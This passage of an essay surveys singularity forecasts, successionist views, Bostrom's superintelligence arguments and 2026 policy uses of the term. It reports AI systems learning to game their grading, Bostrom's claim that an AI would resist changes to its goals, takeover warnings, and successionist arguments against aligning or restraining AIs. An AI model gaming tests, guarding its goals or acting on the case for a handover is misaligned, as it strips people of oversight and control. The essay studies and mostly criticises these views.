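Ray Kurzweil is much more optimistic about the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he argues that information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of technology to make the next. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns." His best evidence is that the amount of computation a dollar buys has risen enormously since the 1930s, even as engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and tiny devices in the brain to connect people to remote computers in the 2030s. By 2045, he predicts, this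 merger with machines will have multiplied human intelligence perhaps a millionfold.

Kurzweil places the singularity in a history of the universe that has six epochs, with humans appearing about halfway through. Information first existed in physical and chemical structures, then in DNA, then in brains, and then in technology. In the fifth epoch people merge with their technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads outward until the universe "wakes up".

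The computing data are much better evidence than the epochs. People remember recent events in finer detail, so any list of the great events of the past will seem to speed up towards the present, no matter when it was written. But even the computing data only show that computation got cheaper, not how much intelligence the extra computation produces.

### What it takes to explode

A simple model makes it easier to see what these writers disagree about. Let *I* stand for the capability of the machines, and suppose that it grows at a rate that depends on how capable they already are:

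*dI/dt = k × I^p*

Here *k* sets the overall speed, and *p* sets how strongly capability feeds back into further growth. If *p* is 1, machines that are twice as capable add capability twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. This is ordinary exponential growth. If *p* is below 1, problems get harder faster than the machines get better at them, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

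With *p* at 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 8.5 and the one after that takes 6. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, at which point capability in the model becomes infinite.

| Value of *p* | Successive doublings, in months | Time to grow about a thousandfold | Infinite at a finite date? |
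|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 … | about 75 years | No |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years | No |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … | about 40 months | Yes, after about 41 months |

Machines improve machines in every row of the table. Good's argument gives us reason to expect this loop, but it doesn't establish the value of *p*, which determines whether the process takes a lifetime or a single term in office.

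Kurzweil's curve belongs in the middle row. A smooth exponential has no special date, and its apparent sharp bend moves when the graph's scale changes. Kurzweil sometimes argues that the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but that curve also stays finite at every date. He accepts this. He expects that around 2045 the curve will pass a level so high that it would seem like a break in history to people living through it.

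Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the bottom row can't hold indefinitely either. Engineers need time to build chips and power stations, and some experiments can't be sped up. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. Then the growth in the bottom row speeds up for about three years before settling into an exponential, with capability growing about four-thousandfold every year. Or suppose there is a hard ceiling at a million times the starting level. Growth would eventually flatten into an S-shape, but after three years capability would have risen nearly seventyfold and the ceiling would hardly have slowed it. Whether physical limits would prevent the upheaval depends on how close they are, and people can't work that out from the equation.

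A more basic problem is that nobody has a unit for *I*, and the shape of its growth curve depends on the unit. If a quantity doubles every year, it grows exponentially, but the number of doublings rises by just one a year.

### The pace in late 2026

The best-known substitute for such a unit is the "time horizon" used by the evaluator METR, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 it was about an hour. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

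In early 2025 METR had put the doubling time at about seven months. The model predicts shorter doublings when *p* is above 1. But companies also spent far more on chips and researchers, which we would expect to shorten the doubling time too, and METR's trend does not separate the two explanations. The time horizon could also become infinite while the machine's intelligence remained finite, because a worker who never loses track of what it is doing can finish a task of any length.

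METR's results support one of Good's premises. Models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation, which are a large part of designing better models. Choosing which research to do is also part of that work, but it is harder to score.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, addresses the loop more directly. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

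If that estimate is right, Good's loop has started, but that doesn't mean it will run away. If AI made research twice as fast and the effect stopped there, each doubling would take half as long and growth would stay exponential. To show an explosion, the forecasters would need evidence that the speed-up keeps growing as the models improve, and that it outpaces the growing difficulty of the problems. The forecasts are serious, careful judgements, and the trend has recently moved in their favour, but are not measurements of *p*.

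Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that people in San Francisco talk of self-improving AI as perhaps a few months off. One man who builds AI at a large laboratory told her casually that he could see no future for humanity except under the rule of a superintelligence, hopefully a kind one. He sounded resigned to Teslo, as if someone else had already decided humanity's purpose.

### Descendants of three kinds

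If the singularity is coming, people alive now are the ancestors of whatever follows. Writers who accept this disagree about what those descendants will be like and how much the prospect should trouble people.

Kurzweil thinks humanity's descendants will be us, with so much machine intelligence added to our own that most of our thinking happens outside the brain. He regards the result as human even where it is no longer biological, because he believes the species is defined by continually going beyond its limits. Someone who believes this can see their own future in the growth of intelligence, as a transhumanist would.

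Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the family comparison more literally. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described future robots as the offspring of human minds, which would inherit our knowledge and culture instead of our genes. He expected them to outcompete biological humans, and hoped people would be proud when the machines called themselves our descendants. People might join them by uploading their minds, but in this view they could also be content with the outcome without living to see it, as a parent can.

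Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Sigal Samuel of Vox, who describes them as people who think AI is "our rightful heir". Because successionists believe AIs could become morally better than humans, they think it is wrong to restrain AIs or even to align them with human values, and they would hand over the world even if humans then died out.

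Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, is the most eminent of them. In a 2023 talk he said that people should not resist succession. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as telling a reporter that "the light of humanity can go on without meat humans". Like Moravec, he compares AIs to children. He asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and said he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

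He set out his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession, to AIs or to augmented humans, is more or less inevitable. He added that people can choose whether to think of the successors as part of humanity and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

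Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a higher standard for the AI that would replace humanity. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. According to *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), Faggella thinks people have a duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside, and he values "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. When the former congressman Brad Carson said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

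On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, the cosmologist Martin Rees has described humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. The episode's title includes the condition "If They're Conscious", which changes the claim considerably.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that few people hold such beliefs, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". The number depends on which beliefs are counted. Émile Torres, a philosopher and a fierce critic of all these views, distinguishes wanting humanity replaced from not much caring whether it survives once posthumans exist (reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, 2025). Others want AI to govern while humans live on in comfort, which would mean giving up a great deal of control but not ending humanity. Williams (2026),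 in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites one person's estimate, Teslo's, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community would accept a handover of control. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had rejected the idea a week earlier.

### Musk's bootloader

Elon Musk has described humanity in almost the same words for twelve years, but his attitude to the description has changed. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his post of 3 August 2014: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that runs when someone switches on a computer and prepares it for the main software.

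At that time Musk sided with humanity. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled that Google's co-founder Larry Page argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for caring so much about humans. In a later interview Musk again called people the bootloader for AI, and said the best case was to merge with it. In April 2025 he posted that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader, this time without the word "unfortunately".

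On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collected the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his real views. Dean Ball of OpenAI understood him to mean that humanity had always been a bootloader for a successor species.

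More innocently, Musk may have meant only that if we do turn out to be a bootloader, there are worse things to have started. He was replying to a user who had pointed out that Musk was already calling the technology "SI" in 2014. *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he had dropped the term "AI" for President Trump's preferred "Super Intelligence" the day before, so the subject was on his mind. He didn't write that humans should disappear, and people could go along if superintelligence spread to the stars. *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that he continued to warn about the risks.

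In an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that aired two weeks later, Musk said that AI might still threaten human survival, that no individual could stop the race, and that he would rather take part than watch, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He wants AI to seek truth and be curious, so that it will find human civilisation worth keeping. But he doubts that people can stay in control of something a million times more intelligent, and expects it to treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. Vinge had used chimpanzees to make the same point in 1993, as a warning.

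On this evidence Marcus went too far, because someone who hopes that AI will preserve humanity is not obviously ready to replace it. But the critics are right that Musk, in his post, measures humanity's success entirely by what happens to the machines. A reader could accept the post without knowing whether any people were still alive. In 2014 the same thought had made Musk unhappy. Torres, in an interview that ZNetwork republished, connects the bootloader remark with the view that people matter only as a means of producing value.

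Such remarks can also give people the same feeling as everyday experiences. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) lists Musk's post among several things that had recently given him the same feeling, including a talk whose slides an AI had obviously written and a friend who, after a couple of days of prompting, set a speedrunning record in a video game he had never run before.

### From ancestry to making way

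The evolutionary argument for succession is that evolution has produced more and more intelligent beings over billions of years, intelligent machines come next, and so people should let them take over. Shapiro, who used to believe something like this, draws on Tegmark for the claim that machines come next. Trees and insects can change only by evolving, humans can also learn, and machines could redesign their own hardware as well. Shapiro thinks there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines. He is probably right, but a claim about what machines could do doesn't give people a reason to let them take over.

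Evolution has no goal, whether intelligence or anything else. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and that can mean becoming simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have done well by losing their guts. Most organisms alive today are still microbes. The line from the first cells through apes to computers is one among millions, and it looks like the main one to people because they are part of it.

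People also easily confuse what something led to with its purpose. The essay in Arena Magazine argues that if Musk is right, humans exist in order to bring superintelligence into existence. The fish whose descendants came ashore were our ancestors, but they did not live for our sake. If evolution had some authority over what people ought to do, it would count at least as much against succession, because it also left people strongly attached to their children.

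Sutton's argument avoids these problems because it is about power, but it has another. If succession is inevitable, it doesn't need people to make way for it, and they have no obligation to welcome it. Succession is also less certain than he suggests. No government speaks for humanity, but governments have sometimes agreed not to build dangerous things. Vinge thought competition made such agreements useless, because a law against advanced AI would only ensure that someone else got it first. He may have been right, but then succession would result from a failure to cooperate, and people would have little reason to be proud of it.

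The comparison with children is more appealing, and it explains why some people find the idea comforting. Arena Magazine gives the example of immigrants who came through Ellis Island and endured hardship for their descendants' sake. But parents have no duty to die to make room for their children, and they usually make room because they have grown old, not because their children are cleverer. Children are also born weak and take about twenty years to become adults' equals, which gives both generations time to learn to live together. In reply to Page and Sutton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that they wanted to play dice with humanity's future.

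A better argument does not appeal to evolution. Some AIs might lead better lives than humans, or do more good, and someone who cares about good wherever it occurs should want them to flourish. On roughly these grounds, an essay from Forethought defends a handover to AIs that pursue the good. It argues that the future will probably go much less well than it could, so a handover only has to improve on that likely future, and that human values will change greatly even without one. It also suggests a deal in which present human values govern nearby space and distant regions go to whatever is most valuable.

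This argument depends on what the AIs are like. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would be readier to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy for their own sake. Nobody can yet confirm that an AI is conscious, so people who gave up their place to AIs now might leave a world with no conscious beings in it. Even if the AIs had all these traits, the proposal would still leave a place for humans, because the universe is very large and people would have a reason to share it with good successors. Torres thinks such coexistence would never last, because the posthumans would find us useless and in the way. If Torres is right, that is a reason not to build them, but it doesn't show whether humans would deserve to be replaced.

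Whatever comes after us will presumably have successors too. If humans matter only for what they lead to, the same is true of the first superintelligence, the one it designs, and every later mind up to the last, which leads to nothing. Some life in this sequence has to be worth living for its own sake, and there seems to be no good reason for that to start only after us.

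## The superintelligence view: humans as the less capable minds

Successionists argue about whether more intelligent minds would deserve to replace humanity. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is mostly about the more practical question of what would happen to people if such minds existed. His definition of superintelligence, which is the usual one, requires superiority to humans in virtually all domains. A chess program doesn't count, however well it plays, because people are better at nearly everything else. The definition covers only performance, so a superintelligence might or might not be conscious and could have almost any goal.

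Like Vinge, Bostrom distinguishes a faster mind from a better one. He adds a third kind, which would combine a huge number of lesser minds.

### A short stretch of a long scale

Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a scale of intelligence on which Einstein is only slightly above the village idiot. Mice and chimpanzees are lower on the scale, and it continues far above Einstein. People tend to picture a scale that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. All human brains have nearly the same design, so Bostrom thinks the gap between two people looks wide only because people spend their lives comparing themselves with one another.

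Part of his evidence that intelligence can extend beyond the human level is physical. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while signals between computers can approach the speed of light. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse. Brains are therefore nowhere near the physical limits of speed and size, but a bigger or faster machine would not necessarily think better, because processor cycles don't measure thinking.

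Bostrom's argument from evolution seems stronger. People with brains much like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, a short time by evolutionary standards, and they built a technological civilisation before evolution could make them much cleverer. He therefore suspects that humans are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". It would then be a strange coincidence for human intelligence to be the upper limit for any mind.

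If he is right, exam results, prizes and reputations rest on differences that a superintelligence would barely notice. This might be a relief to someone who has always felt slow next to a brilliant colleague, though people known for their intelligence would presumably welcome it less. In a BBC talk in 1951, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

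### The gorilla problem

Bostrom begins with the power that intelligence gave humans over other animals. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have somewhat cleverer brains, and over many generations that modest advantage gave them language, technology and complex societies. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He argues that if machines gained a similar advantage over people, the fate of people would depend on the machines.

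In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them.

Hardly anyone hates gorillas, but people clear forest for farms and set snares for other animals where gorillas live. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to just over a thousand, largely because people decided to protect them. Their recovery also supports Russell's point, because gorillas depend on human decisions just as much when people treat them well.

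The comparison with gorillas is imperfect, because gorillas did not design humans and could not test them before letting them loose. People can design and test AI, and Bostrom counts this as our one advantage. Humans also owe their power less to individual cleverness than to what they have learned from one another. A lone person in a rainforest, without tools or training, has little power over a gorilla, and for most of their history people with modern brains did not dominate the planet. A cognitive advantage can therefore take a very long time to turn into power. It would probably take machines much less time, because companies train them on what humans have already written down, and what one machine learns can be copied directly to a million others.

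### Why a cleverer machine need not be kinder

None of this would matter much if greater intelligence brought greater kindness. Psychologists have begun to study whether lay people expect it to, and Bostrom thinks nobody should count on it. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. (Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't move you along the other.)

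A chess program, for example, scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. The score sets the program's goal, so if a programmer reverses the score's sign, the program will search just as skillfully for ways to get itself checkmated. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might understand human morality and use that understanding to predict what people would do to stop it.

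Some human evidence also supports the thesis. Of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews, eight had doctorates.

Some philosophers, especially those influenced by Kant, would object that a fully rational being would recognise what morality requires and be motivated to do it. Bostrom can grant this, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine with great skill of this kind could be very dangerous even if a Kantian would not call it fully rational.

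A more serious limitation is that the thesis claims only that a cruel or indifferent superintelligence is possible, not that it is likely. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and systems that learn from human writing may pick up human concerns along with human knowledge. The thesis denies that a superintelligence is guaranteed to be benevolent, but showing that it would probably be dangerous requires further premises about how people actually build it.

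One such premise is Bostrom's claim that the same means serve many different goals, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, questions whether a machine that could rewrite itself completely would have a stable goal to protect. When a system changes itself, something has to stay fixed for us to call the result the same system. Perrier represents the change by an operator *U* and the system's way of telling its own parts apart by an operator *D*. If their order makes no difference (*UD* = *DU*), the system can change and still recognise itself. If the order matters, the change generally spreads to the system's picture of itself, and the system is not guaranteed to remain one continuing agent.

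That is a fair challenge to careless claims about what "it" will want a thousand versions from now. But a machine that could rewrite its tests of identity might have good reason not to. And people would not be much safer with a powerful machine whose goals kept drifting.

### One scale or many skills

Bostrom's long line raises the question of what it measures. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, gave the most precise answer in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

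*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, which could be anything from a coin-guessing game to a simulated city. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The sum runs over every environment a computer could produce, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

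Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with a complexity of 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one would get a total of about 0.113. An agent that scored 0.8 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one would get about 0.101. By this measure the first agent is more intelligent, though many people would say the second is.

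The formula puts a human, a mouse and a machine on one scale, but no one can calculate an exact score because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, so changing the language changes the weights. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed how much this choice matters and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Perhaps it is best seen as a family of scales, one for each way of deciding what counts as simple.

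Some critics say that intelligence is many skills with no common unit. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" therefore has no clear meaning. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later, which hardly any person could do. There is no sensible unit for comparing that skill with writing a sonnet. Psychologists do find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but those people all share a type of brain, so the finding doesn't show that very different minds can be ranked on one scale.

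Bostrom's supporters can reasonably reply that they do not need a single scale. A machine that outperforms people at every task ranks above them however the tasks are weighted. If it outperforms them at nearly every task, people can rank higher only if the few exceptions are given enormous weight. Gorillas are still stronger than people and better at climbing, but this has given them no control over their forests. Control depends on skills that bring power, and Bostrom's list of these includes strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money.

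The reply shows that a machine could be better than people, but not how much better, and Bostrom's picture of humanity as a short stretch on a long line depends on distances. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A machine can be a thousand times faster than a person, or make a thousand copies of itself, but nobody has defined what a thousand times smarter would be, so people who feel tiny next to that number are comparing themselves with an undefined quantity.

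The tasks that bring power may not be the ones that give human lives their worth. Being a better hacker, for example, doesn't make someone a better friend. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling machines "superhuman" when they merely outperform people at tasks.

### Overseers, wards, partners and victims

If machines did outperform people at nearly everything, people would need another role. Russell wants people to be overseers who set the machines' goals and can always switch them off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give the machines a reason to ask and to let people stop them. Overseers would rely on authority instead of ability, as patients do when they refuse the advice of surgeons who know far more than they do. But a patient can also turn to courts, whose judges are roughly as capable as the surgeon. The overseers of a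 superintelligence could turn to nobody as capable as it is, except perhaps other machines, and would have to approve work they could not understand.

Wards would be safe and comfortable but not in charge. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees in a nature reserve gives people this role, and so do hopes for a kind machine ruler. Wards might have very good lives, and Bostrom's later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), is about what people could do with themselves if everything went well. But they would lose the power to decide their own standing. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, discusses this loss in legal terms. Roman law treated slaves as property, and English common law merged a wife's legal person with her husband's. Both groups became full legal persons only after moral and political struggle. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person today, but that none has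 to and none should for now. He suggests that under superintelligence, the question may become whether the machines "will recognize us".

In the more flattering idea of partnership, people would contribute goals, taste or experience, and machines would do the rest. Kurzweil's merger is the extreme version. But partnerships can be short-lived. For some years after computers overtook the best human chess players, a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, until the programs became so good that the person had little to add. People might remain useful for longer if they set the team's goals than if they only suggest moves.

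People could also be victims, killed or dispossessed by machines pursuing other goals. This is by far the worst of the roles, but calling people victims implies that they have something worth protecting. The roles can also blend, as when an overseer approves everything because checking is too hard and so more or less becomes a ward.

### What companies and governments now mean by the word

By late 2026, politicians and companies were using "superintelligence" to mean things that had little in common, and they described people's place beside them very differently.

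Opponents of superintelligence have stayed closest to Bostrom's meaning. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes superintelligence as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both the left and the right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' polling 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status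 quo.

The signatories treat people as citizens whose consent developers need. Even if the technology turned out to be safe, the public could still reject it. The institute lists economic obsolescence and losses of freedom and dignity among the dangers, alongside extinction. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it also looks forward to a "pro-human" renaissance built on AI tools, so it does not ask people to choose between humanity and AI in general.

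Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, portrays people as individual users with large ambitions. In the July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he promises everyone a superintelligence that will help them create things, have adventures, be better friends and become the people they aspire to be. He contrasts Meta with rivals who, he thinks, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to "live on a dole of its output". He notes that 90 per cent of people were farmers 200 years ago, and thinks technology has since freed people to choose their own pursuits.

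This version of partnership is appealing and has much in common with the transhumanist idea of the self as a project. But Zuckerberg also expects the system to know its users deeply, through devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do. A machine that understands people much better than they understand themselves, and advises them all day on what to become, would influence their aspirations as well as serve them. Wang's warning is a further problem for Meta. Wang finds it difficult to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly superior machine, and urges leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. If Wang is right about control, it is hard to see how billions of people could each direct their own superintelligence.

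Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, puts human control first. His *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as going far beyond human performance at all tasks, but he wants to build something narrower. His Project Syndicate essay, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), calls for systems that are superintelligent in particular domains and that "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) reports that Microsoft will accept less capability in exchange for control.

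In Suleyman's plan, people both control the machines and benefit from them. The plan's limited scope makes it more believable, because doctors can test a system that only diagnoses disease more easily than one that does everything. But by his own definition, such a system is not a superintelligence. It would also be hard for people to keep control "forever", since their successors or Microsoft's competitors might make the machines more general.

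The US government has gone furthest in changing the term. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that federal agencies must use the new term in most official communications, but the law still covers the same technologies. These include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The new term therefore applies even to spam filters, which surpass people only at sorting email.

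The White House portrays people favourably, as innovators with machines that "amplify human ingenuity". The gorilla problem does not arise because the definition assumes that humans set the goals, an ability Russell fears they might lose. However, according to Giella, Trump added on 4 December that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

Some politicians have resisted the change. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to reserve "super intelligence" for systems at or near that level. When Senator Bernie Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence, he means something that could overpower humanity, but an official who follows the order might take him to mean every AI system in the country. People who hear ordinary software called superintelligent might feel outclassed by it, or might stop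 finding the word impressive.

### The risk argument as a defence of humanity

People who warn about superintelligence see themselves as defending humanity, though they often seem to have a low opinion of humans because they think machines will outdo us at almost everything. The underlying fear, as Müller describes it, is that AI may end "the era of human control on planet Earth". In November 2026, two of the field's best-known researchers explained why they think that could happen soon.

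Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and had joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September, gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He opened by saying that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", as humans do today. Donald Trump or anyone in the audience would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen is to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or shortly afterwards.

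By this definition, a takeover could leave everyone alive as wards, so Christiano's warning is about self-government as well as survival.

*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also told the audience that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The claim is startling, but weaker than it may sound. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths there. AI would overtake it as the most likely single cause if the chance of dying from AI were a little over 20 per cent, so someone could agree with Christiano and still expect most of the audience to die of something else. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms right now.

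Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and hosts the lectures, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also reports the reasoning behind the alarm, which is that developers reward AI systems for high scores, not quite the same thing as being helpful, and the systems are learning to game the grading. The orthogonality thesis needs this sort of premise, which gives a reason to think that real machines, and not just imaginary paperclip makers, could end up with goals that nobody intended.

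The argument can fail at several points. A system that games its tests may have no long-term goals, developers may learn to catch it, and a machine that tried to seize power might do so clumsily enough for people to stop it. Christiano's percentages are his own judgements, but he knows the technology very well, and because he sits on the board of a company that builds it, he has little obvious motive to exaggerate its dangers. He has also said publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

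Christiano and Sutton agree that much more intelligent machines could end up in charge. Sutton thinks people should accept this, and Christiano wants them to prevent it. To take Christiano's side, people have to believe that they are worth protecting even if they are the less capable minds. The orthogonality thesis gives this belief some support, because it implies that a more intelligent mind is not automatically a better one. Anyone who accepts this should find it harder to justify the treatment of gorillas on the grounds that humans are more intelligent. They also need another account of what makes humans valuable.

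## The religious and conservative defence of human limits

Religious thinkers and bioconservatives think human worth comes from something other than intelligence or strength, so in their view a more capable mind would not by itself make people worth less. They worry that people will damage the source of that worth while trying to improve themselves, but they disagree about what the source is. Jürgen Habermas, Michael Sandel and Francis Fukuyama describe it without relying on God, whereas the Vatican calls it God's gift in two texts from 2026.

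### A life that someone else designed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas opposes letting parents enhance their children's genes. His argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) starts from what people need in order to treat one another as equals. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* explains that, for Habermas, each person must be able to see themselves as the author of their own life history and must treat others in the same way.

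Until now, nobody else has chosen a person's genes. Parents who pick genes for musical talent have a purpose in mind for the child, as parents who pay for piano lessons always have. But a teenager can object to an upbringing and reject much of it, which isn't possible with a genome. Habermas concludes that designed children may grow up unable to see themselves as sole authors of their lives, or as equals of the people who designed them. In *The Future of Human Nature*, a review with the same title as the book, the philosopher Neil Levy points out that Habermas would still allow parents to prevent very serious congenital defects, since they can safely assume that the child would agree.

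According to Mary Varney Rorty, Habermas separates questions of justice between citizens from questions about who people take themselves to be as members of the species. Liberal states usually leave the second kind alone, because citizens of different faiths will never agree on the answers. Habermas makes an exception for genetic design because rules of justice are for people who see themselves as free and equal, and he fears that design would weaken that self-understanding. The harm would come from people knowing they had been designed, even if the genes themselves only benefited them.

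Bostrom replies that a woman whose parents chose her genes has as much choice about her life as one whose genes came by chance, and perhaps more if the changes made her healthier or more talented. He adds that people in the 1970s were wrong when they made equally gloomy predictions about children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The philosopher Hans Jonas warned of a "future bondage of the living to the dead", and Bostrom answers that descendants with better technology could undo whatever they disliked.

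That last reply is the strongest against Habermas, because his contrast with upbringing depends on genes being permanent. The other two partly miss his point. A man who wins a job in a lottery and a man whose uncle arranged it may have identical careers, but only the second has to live with his uncle's plans for him. And the first parents to use in vitro fertilisation wanted a child but did not specify what sort. Still, Habermas is predicting how people will feel, and he writes only that we "cannot rule out" the harm. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?*, written twenty years after the book, tries to rebuild the case using his wider theories of modernity and moral discussion.

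Even if Habermas is right, his argument applies only to designing other people, so a transhumanist who wants to alter only themselves can accept it.

### Talents as gifts

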